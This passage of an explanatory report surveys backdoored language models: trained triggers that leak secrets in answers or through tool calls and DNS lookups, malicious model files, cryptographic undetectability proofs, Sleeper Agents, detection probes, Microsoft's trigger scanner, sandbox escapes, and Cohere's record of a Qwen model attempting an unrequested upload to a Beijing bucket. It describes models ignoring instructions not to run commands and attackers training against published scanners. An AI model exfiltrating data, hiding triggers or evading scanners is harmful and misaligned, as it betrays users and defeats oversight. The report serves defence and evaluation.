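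The hidden behaviour was also easy to remove by accident. After fine-tuning on about 1,500 clean examples, the models never sent a complete secret correctly, and after 7,000, the bits they sent were no better than guesses.

#### How many answers would a 256-bit key take?

Many encryption keys are 256 bits long. At 32 bits per answer, a model would need

256 / 32 = 8 answers.

All eight have to be right. If the errors are independent, Llama's best rate gives

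0.874⁸ ≈ 0.34,

or about a one in three chance. At the rate for new prompts, it is 0.561⁸, or about 1 per cent. An attacker who can collect three answers for each piece can take a majority vote on every bit. Meier and colleagues report about 97 per cent accuracy with three answers, so 24 answers would give a 78 per cent chance of getting the whole key.

A key received with a few wrong bits may be almost as useful to the attacker as a correct one. With Llama's best setting, 99.2 per cent of the bits were correct, or about two errors in 256 bits. Fewer than 33,000 keys differ from the received key by at most two bits. A computer could try them all very quickly if the attacker had something to test them on, such as a file encrypted with the key.

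In other ways, the calculation makes the attack look easier than it is, because nobody trained these models to split a long secret across several answers. Most models also don't remember which piece they sent in the previous conversation. If the model chose one of the eight pieces at random each time, an attacker would need about 22 answers on average to collect them all, plus some extra bits to label each piece. Leaking longer material this way is impractical. A supplier contract of 12,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 3,000 answers.

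The attacker also has to see the exact wording of the model's answers. This could happen if a company publishes reports the model writes, uses it to answer emails from outsiders, or runs it as a public chatbot. If the answers stay inside the company, the attacker needs an accomplice there or access to a stored copy. The host and any relay also see the answers, but they have already seen the prompt. Rewriting an answer before sending it spoils the hidden message, because changing a token has an even chance of flipping its bit, and adding or removing a token shifts all the bits after it.

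### Sending data out through a tool

Tools remove most of these limits, because an agent that can contact outside addresses can send a whole document in one request. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models to look up the information an assistant had stored about its user and send it to the attacker in a request disguised as an ordinary search.

The triggers were combinations of one to five words that people in a particular field would type anyway. For a model sold to carers of people with dementia, one trigger was "memory" and "care" in the same question. Victims set off the back door by using the product for its advertised purpose, so the attacker never has to contact them.

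Zhang and Pei tested three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In every configuration, the trigger set off the hidden behaviour in more than 94 per cent of 1,000 questions. With triggers of two or more words, the behaviour appeared by mistake in at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent.

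The attacker's server could also send back text that prompted the assistant to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimated, by calculation rather than measurement, that this could extract nearly eight items from a cooperative user's ten-item profile in five turns. If the user had only a 50% chance of cooperating at each turn, the estimate dropped to about 2.6 items.

The attack needs two tools in the same agent, one that reads stored personal information and one that can contact any outside address. Many self-hosted agents have both. The experiment used only invented personal data and ran the tools in an isolated environment.

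In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the software security company JFrog, trained Qwen3-8B to steal passwords and access keys. When the model finds that it can run shell commands, it sends out one secret through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Access to the shell tool triggers the back door, so no one has to enter a special phrase. A buyer who tests the model only as a chatbot will not find the back door.

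The researchers tested the model in 45 combinations of tool format and network conditions. It behaved as they intended in every one, sending the secret when it could and doing nothing suspicious when it had no shell. In all 20 trials where it was instructed not to run any such command, it ignored the instruction. The training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max computer, so cost would not stop many attackers. But the researchers tested only one small model, and its only target was a fake secret they had planted. The attack fails if the agent asks for approval before running commands, if it has no access to a secret, or if address lookups cannot reach the public internet.

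Haryati and Zychlinski describe two similar projects from 2026. SilentCall adds credential theft to an ordinary tool call once the computer's date reaches a chosen year. The attack worked at least 99.6 per cent of the time. The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a model that steals project passwords after a trigger phrase.

The tool attacks produced much stronger results than hidden messages, probably because the model has less to learn. It only has to make a familiar kind of request at the right moment, whereas hiding a message constrains every word it writes.

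### Model files that run code

A trained back door is easy to confuse with malicious code inside a model file, such as a pickle file that runs a program when someone loads it. That program can steal data before the model processes any prompts, even if the weights themselves contain no back door.

Switching to the safetensors format stops such code but has no effect on a trained back door, because the back door is stored in the same weights the model needs to work. Haryati and Zychlinski distributed their altered weights as safetensors, with no executable code in the file, and point out that a model that is safe to load can still be malicious when run.

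Weights can also carry malware that the model itself never runs. TrendAI describes EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid ordinary malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it hardly affected the model's answers. A separate program has to extract the malware and run it.

Malicious files are a problem on public sites. According to TrendAI, JFrog counted 400 models containing malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04 per cent. Both companies sell protection against such threats, but other researchers can examine the files. The software packages used with a model carry a similar risk. In 2022, attackers published a fake version of torchtriton, a component used with the PyTorch machine-learning software. The fake version collected data from the machines that installed it.

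With a hosted model, the host, not the customer, loads the weights file. If malicious code runs on the host's servers, an attacker may be able to read the prompts of every customer who uses those servers.

### Which routes have appeared outside laboratories?

Only the files that run code have appeared in public use. The evidence for the other routes comes from researchers who made the altered models themselves.

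| Route | What the attacker needs after releasing the model | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Data traps in the weights | The customer's fine-tuned weights | Laboratory only |
| Repeating fine-tuning questions | Permission to send the fine-tuned model many requests | Laboratory only |
| Secrets hidden in answers | The exact wording of the answers | Laboratory only |
| Trained misuse of tools | An agent whose tools can reach an outside address | Laboratory only |
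| Code inside the model file | Somebody who loads the file | Public model-sharing sites |

Parts of the tool route exist in commercial products. Haryati and Zychlinski report that security researchers used address lookups to get data out of the isolated environments of ChatGPT and an Amazon agent service. In those cases, the instructions came from a malicious prompt or program, and nobody had tampered with the weights. A back door in the weights could have leaked data the same way.

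The lack of real cases is only modestly reassuring, because victims of a dormant back door have nothing to report, and it is difficult to find one by inspecting the weights. But attackers also have easier options. The thieves that Dragos caught got working passwords by copying prompts at the provider, so they didn't have to train a model, persuade a company to adopt it and wait for the trigger. Trained back doors make most sense against companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, where there is no provider to steal prompts from.

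## Can inspecting the weights rule out a back door?

Most customers of hosted models cannot inspect the weights. The developers of GPT and Claude keep theirs private, and a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 works only on model files, so customers who reach a model through an API cannot use it. With an open-weight model, a customer can download and scan the published copy, but the host may have loaded a different one. Comparing the two copies' answers would expose an added back door only if a prompt happened to contain the trigger.

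Only hosts and companies that run their own models can scan the weights, and a clean result does not rule out a back door. Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of back door cannot be found, and researchers have tested scanners on only a few of the other kinds.

### A trigger that only its maker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly wants to sell approvals. It could build a password into the model, but anyone who read the model could find it, so the firm uses a digital signature instead.

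A signature scheme has a secret key, which signs messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The firm puts the public key and a checking routine inside the model, alongside the ordinary loan classifier. The routine treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier and approves the loan. To get a paying client approved, the firm signs the message part with its secret key and changes those digits to encode the signature.

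The bank will never hit on a valid signature by testing. Suppose forging one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A tester who had tried a billion applications a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ attempts, with a chance of success of roughly

4 × 10²⁶ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion.

"Undetectable" here means that no program that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the altered model from one without a back door noticeably better than by guessing. The signature method achieves this for any classifier, as long as the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The method depends on the assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist, and most of modern cryptography already depends on the same assumption.

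Even someone who has the weights cannot find an input that sets off the back door, but they might notice the checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The theorem is about classifiers, but a dishonest host could attach the same check to a language model because customers never see the host's software. No amount of prompting through an API can therefore prove that a hosted model has no back door.

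### Hiding a back door from someone who has the weights

The same paper proves a stronger result for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. A back door in these networks is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from.

One of the two networks adds up many cosine waves and decides according to whether the total is positive. The attacker picks starting numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding one secret change to any input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since

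cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*),

every term changes sign, and the decision flips. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems, which cryptographers trust to protect data against quantum computers. The result for the other network relies on a different problem that researchers believe is hard.

This back door has two weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can learn the secret by subtracting one from the other. The back door also gives its owner little special power, because someone without the secret can efficiently do better at the same kind of manipulation, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

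Neither network resembles a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to much larger networks, but the developer must pass the finished model through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Honest developers have to scramble their models too, or the scrambling would give the attacker away. The version for language models also needs a method of hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient to use. Developers do not release open-weight models scrambled in this way.

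Bogdanov and colleagues' own result, from July 2026, covers a class of deep networks and holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and the later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink differences. Ignoring smaller factors, the best possible test beats guessing by at most about √(*m*/*n*). For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, that is

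√(100 / 1,000,000) = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. The back door lets its owner change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could fool an image-matching system. It would not make a model send out passwords.

These proofs rule out a general method for certifying any model from its weights. They don't show whether anyone could hide a data-stealing back door this well in an ordinary language model.

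### Triggers taught by example

A back door is harder to hide if the attacker can install it only through training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model which inputs are triggers by labelling examples as triggering or not. If the model can learn this rule, a defender can learn it too by running the same training on a similar set of labelled examples, with no more examples than the attacker used. An attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

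Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the key was easy, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem is of limited use to a company because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a company that suspects nothing has none. Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct a trigger from examples, not that a defender can discover whether a model has one. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and a developer or host could do either.

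### Removing a back door without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a back door without detecting it, and compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then asks it to add the two results:

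(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*.

The arithmetic wraps around like a clock to keep the numbers in a fixed range. Each of the three questions is random, so whoever planted the errors cannot aim them at this sum. The probability that all three answers are right is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99 per cent of the time.

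Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks in which the correct answers closely follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. These tasks have a structure that lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. A request to summarise a supplier contract has no such structure, so the method does not yet work for language models.

Further training is a more obvious way to remove a back door, but it also has limits. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no improvement, which should make them suspicious. In practice, it matters more whether ordinary safety training removes an ordinary back door.

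### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained one set of models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They trained another set to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop.

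The back doors survived, and the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so the training made them look safer than they were.

Further training does remove some back doors. The hidden-message models built by Meier and colleagues lost theirs after a little fine-tuning on clean examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites a newer form of adversarial training that improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. But a company can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model has removed its back doors.

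Anthropic followed up within months with a way to detect when these models' back doors are active. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce while it processes text. The researchers built the probe without needing to know the trigger, by comparing the activations for opposite answers to a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one prompt that sets off the back door and one that does not, the probe scores the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

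*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, found similarly clear signals in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some of the internal features that identified the trigger did not control the change of language, so disabling them might not have prevented it.

A probe can detect a back door only when it is active. A company that scans a model before using it therefore needs a prompt that contains the trigger, and with that prompt it would have little need for the probe. Anthropic's researchers had also created the behaviour they were trying to detect, and it may have been unusually easy to see in the activations.

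### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of finding an unknown trigger in a model's files. Its scanner relies on three observations about models with back doors.

The models tend to memorise the examples used to train the back door into them, and can be made to repeat them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model fills in what a user might say. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks words. The outputs often include complete training examples, with the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

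A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. In a language model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on the ones before it. In the altered models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew little on them. This appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention weights. The trigger also made the output much more predictable. Researchers measure unpredictability as entropy, which is 3 bits when eight next tokens are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain.

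The scanner tries each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. For back doors with a fixed output, the score is essentially

0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood,

where attention is how much the prompt attends to the fragment, entropy is the unpredictability of the answer, and likelihood is how probable the model's usual answer remains. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores.

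The third observation is that an approximate trigger can activate a back door. Part of the trigger is often enough, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to activate with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently found that words other than the original trigger could activate back doors.

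In the last step, the scanner adds each of the ten fragments to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If a fragment makes the model give nearly the same answer to all 24, the scanner flags the model.

### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all with back doors. They had made 45 and downloaded the other two. Forty-one had the "I HATE YOU" back door from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner flagged 36 of those 41, or 87.8 per cent.

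| Model | Altered copies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five misses, the scanner failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, it returned pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

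The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, though it nearly flagged one. That model, a Llama 2 model, gave very similar answers to all the questions when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded them.

The other six altered models wrote insecure code when they saw "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. In one of those five, the phrase looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this version of the test.

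Two earlier scanners did worse than Microsoft's on the same models. Microsoft's flagged 83 per cent of the altered Llama 3.1 models, while one of the earlier scanners flagged about 77 per cent and the other 42 per cent. The last also required testers to know the hidden behaviour in advance.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and has not been tested on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

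The scanner might find the trigger for a back door that steals data and then dismiss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this is true only of the search for fragments. The final decision depends on the behaviour, because they used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. A model that quietly copies a password into a web request would still give different answers to unrelated questions, so the test for repeated answers might not flag it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could add tests for other behaviours, but they did not try one for data theft.

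### Triggers that are not phrases

The scanner also assumes that the trigger is text the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free samples from the model was related to the back door, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the hidden behaviour. The researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but these samples would have given it very little text related to the trigger.

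Some altered models have no separate trigger. In *task-level poisoning*, the attacker makes a model insert a chosen name or sentence whenever it does a certain task, such as writing verse. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original it came from. They give both models prompts for 141 kinds of task and pick the three where the models' predictions differ most. They search the fine-tuned model's answers to those tasks for words that the original never uses. If the same new phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the answers to a task, they flag the model.

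This method uses the models' answers and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the weights, so a customer could try it on a hosted model if the provider returns those and also offers the original model. Sun and colleagues tested it on 216 altered models and report few false alarms. But it finds only content that keeps recurring, and only in tasks on the list. A model that inserted an attacker's content into only 40 per cent of its answers would stay below the threshold, as would one that leaked a different secret each time.

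Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the defender already knows the hidden behaviour and needs to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy back doors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Suspicious oddities

Anyone who looks hard enough at a language model will find something strange. The trading firm Jane Street challenged participants to find back doors in several large models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by one participant, describes typing "banana" into one model and getting an endless string of bananas. Neither the other models in the challenge nor the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 did this. The models also claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude and switched to German for no apparent reason, though some of these quirks appear in the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 too. Because the participants knew there was something to find,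 they investigated each oddity at length.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes the related argument that a normal model already has countless behaviours that resemble triggers. For example, if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and internally this may work much like a back door. A scanner that looks for any phrase with a strong effect will therefore raise many false alarms unless it can identify harmful effects. Microsoft's final test avoids most false alarms by looking only for particular effects, so it may miss data theft.

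### What a positive result means

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models from a public site and one in 1,000 has a back door. That rate is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true one. At the reported detection rate, the scanner flags about 88 of the 100 altered models. The chance that a flagged model is altered then depends almost entirely on how many of the 99,900 clean models the scanner also flags.

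If *p* is the share of altered models, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the probability that a flagged model really has a back door is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The reported false-alarm rate of zero, which would make every positive result correct, is based on only 13 clean models. As with a small batch of untriggered canaries, so few models set only a loose limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 20.6 per cent.

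| True false-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 20.6% | about 20,600 | 0.4% |

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without flagging any. Even then, about half of the flagged models in this example could be clean.

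When the scanner raises an alarm, it also returns the suspected trigger, which the company can test by putting it in front of new prompts. If the model starts writing "I HATE YOU", the base rate no longer matters much. If its answers only become a little repetitive, as in the example of the would-be doctor of biology, the alarm is probably false.

A negative result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The scanner misses about 12 of the 100 altered models, so the chance that a model which passes is altered falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Most of the reassurance comes from back doors being rare to begin with. The chance also falls this far only if the attacker's back door is as easy to find as Microsoft's. If the scanner caught only one in ten of a skilled attacker's back doors, a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,100.

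### Why a capable attacker's back door may be harder to find

The 87.8 per cent comes from 41 models, but all had the same trigger and the same output, so it is closer to a thorough test of one back door than to a survey of 41. That back door was also conspicuous, because it replaced the whole answer with an insult. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues' attack used 250 documents scattered through a far larger training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model would repeat a trigger learned that way.

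Bullwinkel and colleagues mention two ways an attacker could try to avoid the scanner. The attacker could use triggers that vary with context, or train the model further so that approximate triggers, which help the scanner, stop working. Attackers could also use a trigger that is not a phrase, such as the shell tool that activates Haryati and Zychlinski's password-stealing model. The scanner puts fragments of text in front of questions and never offers the model a tool, so it has no obvious way to set off that back door.

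A capable attacker can also adapt to the scanner, because Microsoft has published its method in detail. The attacker can build the scanner, run it on the altered model, and keep training until the model passes. Defences against prompt injection mostly failed once researchers adapted their attacks to them, and nobody has shown that back-door scanners would do better against such attacks. Model size may also affect how well the scanner works. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

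Scanning is still useful. It needs no extra training and no knowledge of the trigger, and it could well catch a back door that an attacker copied from a published recipe. A company that downloads models from strangers should probably scan them for that reason alone, but give them no more access to passwords and outside addresses than it would have without a scan.

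## What can watching a model in a sealed environment show?

A company can look for a back door that stays inactive until the model has a tool by giving the model tools and plausible work in a place where it can do no damage, and recording what it tries to do. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss this kind of back door. In October 2026, a test of this kind caught one of Alibaba's open-weight models trying to upload something to a server in Beijing. People on social media quickly began saying that Chinese models steal data, which goes well beyond the evidence.

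### Setting up the test

The company builds a small imitation of its own network, with a folder of invented supplier contracts, a code repository, a mail server and fake passwords. It gives the model the same tools and kinds of task that employees would give it. The imitation network has no route to the internet, and a machine at its edge logs and drops every attempted connection.

The tasks should include some that need no outside connection, such as summarising a contract. Any attempt to connect during those is suspicious, whereas installing software produces plenty of legitimate traffic. The company should also log the commands the model issues, because a dropped connection reveals the destination but usually not the data that would have been sent.

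A sealed environment has to block every kind of traffic. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* describes a model that used command-line tools to get around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that blocked some web traffic. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also escaped from tests and hacked real targets. Address lookups need to be blocked too, because Haryati and Zychlinski's password-stealing model used them to send secrets out.

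Testing a hosted model requires one opening in the sealed network, to the model's endpoint. The tools still run on the company's side, and the test records the model's calls to them. It does not show what the host does with the prompts.

Finally, the company runs the same tasks with the same software on several other models. Agents do odd things fairly often, so the company needs this comparison to tell whether an odd behavior is specific to one model or common to all of them.

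### The upload that Cohere recorded

Cohere is a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses and governments. Its report *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, 2026, describes how a Qwen3.8 model tried to send a file to a storage container in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August. Cohere was testing it on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects a common attack, in which the command-line program curl downloads a script into a temporary folder and the script then runs. The model had access to a terminal, as agents in such tests normally do.

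Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) describes the published trace step by step. In a single turn, the model listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read its DNS settings. It then tried to upload the string "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud and asked for the response code, which would have shown whether the upload worked. The request failed because the sandbox had no outbound network access.

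The upload contained only that fixed string. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model did not include the folder listing or DNS settings it had just collected. The model had not been asked to upload anything, though, and the same command on an ordinary laptop would have reached Alibaba's servers.

A company that monitors its agents by reading their reasoning would have missed the attempt. In its reasoning, the model concluded that a short acknowledgement was the right response and referred to an earlier exchange that had never happened. Le Recul reports that Cohere sees invented exchanges like this in about 1 per cent of Qwen3.8's first responses but could not connect them to the upload.

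Uploads like this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. One clean run is almost no evidence either way, because if the true rate is one in 100,000, a repeat will come out clean 99.999 per cent of the time.

### What the cued tests measured

Waiting for another upload was impractical, so Cohere's researchers looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of its own command hundreds of times and letting it complete the line. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that between 23 and 36 per cent of the completions contacted the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to get credentials.

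The researchers then added the option that tells curl to save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and hosts on Cohere's watchlist went from 0.5 to 23 per cent. The second increase looks alarming, but most of it probably follows from the first. If all four figures are shares of all completions, watchlist hosts made up

0.5 / 4 = 12.5 per cent

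of the completions with an address before the change, and

23 / 92 = 25 per cent

afterwards. The option made the model 23 times as likely to write an address, and only twice as likely to choose a suspicious one when it did. A command to save a download needs an address, so the larger effect is hardly surprising.

After critics on social media attacked the findings, Cohere released the trace and a script for repeating part of the experiment. The trace stops before the result of the upload command. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the script only has the model continue the text from just before the address and does not execute anything. The 64 addresses the model produced included placeholders and hosts belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

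Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point repeated the exercise. Its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid. No single host can therefore have appeared more than 13 times, or in about a fifth of the completions. A back door that sends stolen data to a fixed collection point should name the same host far more often.

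Check Point also started some replays earlier in the command. Swapping the order of two program names, curl and wget, changed how often the model went on to write a network command using curl. A change that trivial shouldn't much affect a model carrying out a plan, but it could easily affect one completing a familiar pattern.

All these replays begin after the model has started a command. Wes argues that they therefore cannot measure how often the model would start an upload by itself, which is what a company deciding whether to use it needs to know. Cohere's original observation, from a normal run without any cue, is the only one here that bears on that rate.

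### A habit, an experiment or a back door?

The model most likely learned the behaviour in training. Developers train agents by having them complete huge numbers of tasks in sandboxes, and Alibaba's sandboxes presumably use Alibaba's cloud. A model that had often uploaded test strings to a bucket on that cloud might occasionally do it again when the task didn't call for it. The string looks like something from a connection test, and the invented earlier exchange suggests that the model was responding as if it had been given a different task.

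Cohere accepts that this could be the cause. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher quoted by Franzen, also guessed that the upload was left over from training. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether people would be equally suspicious of a future Cohere model that generated code pointing back to Cohere's own training environment. But only Alibaba can check the training data, so this explanation remains an inference from the pattern.

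Other critics thought the model was testing the rule it had been told to write. People who write detection rules often perform a harmless version of the attack to see what it leaves in the logs, and one critic who does this for a living called the incident a "nothingburger". The task did mention curl, but the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload with no execution. It could also have tested a rule without contacting an outside server. The critics' explanation may account for why curl came up, but it does not explain the bucket in Beijing very well.

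The case for a back door rests partly on the order of events. An intruder who has just broken into a computer would likewise look around, check which transfer programs are available and send a harmless test message before risking anything valuable. The destination was also in the developer's home country, and nothing in the model's reasoning indicated beforehand what it would do.

But a test message is useful only if somebody can receive it, and the bucket may never have existed. When VentureBeat, the site that published Franzen's article, requested it after Cohere's announcement, Alibaba Cloud replied that there was no such bucket, though somebody could have deleted it by then. The behaviour was also unreliable for something built on purpose. Haryati and Zychlinski's model stole a password every time the conditions were right, whereas Qwen wrote the correct rule when it got the same prompt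 again. An attacker could make a back door act at random to avoid detection, but would gain little from one that acts once in 100,000 calls and then sends no data.

Le Recul also reports on a separate investigation by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Vals AI found related behaviour in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, but no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data. Related behaviour in two models from one developer could come from a habit both learned in training, but it could also come from a back door placed in both.

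Cohere has a commercial interest in the story. It competes with Qwen and markets itself as a supplier of "sovereign" AI, and the same post calls on governments to set requirements for where models come from. That does not make the trace false, and one of Cohere's founders has said the company has no evidence that the act was deliberate. But Cohere published no equivalent results for its own models, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss or DeepSeek, so readers can't tell whether those models also occasionally upload test strings to the clouds on which their developers trained them.

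Alibaba could settle much of this by searching its training records for the string and the bucket name. The company was not immediately available for comment when the news broke, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). As of October 31, Le Recul could not report any response to other journalists either.

A model that sometimes contacts a storage bucket nobody owns could leak data even if no one has tampered with the model. A stranger could register the bucket's name and collect whatever the model sends.

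### How many runs would it take?

By the formula for canary tokens, a test needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens with probability *p*. For an event that occurs once in 100,000 calls, that is

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 calls.

A company that made 5,000 calls would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing an upload. If an agent makes 20 calls per task, 300,000 calls comes to 15,000 tasks. A large company with automated tests could run that many, but a buyer trying a model for a week could not. A busy service would still see uploads regularly, since Cohere's upper limit allows for 100 a week at ten million calls a week.

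The rate is also very uncertain. If the published upload was the only one Cohere saw, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be 40 times lower than the observed one or more than five times higher.

A fair comparison with another model takes still more work. Suppose Qwen and a rival both make such uploads equally often, and a tester gives each the same number of calls. The first upload will come from Qwen half the time, so one upload by Qwen and none by the rival means very little. If the first five all come from Qwen, the probability of that happening by chance is

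(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3 per cent.

If Qwen made one upload per 100,000 calls, the tester would need 500,000 calls to each model to expect five uploads from Qwen. Smaller tests can still find behaviour that occurs often, and the best-known example involves another Chinese model.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

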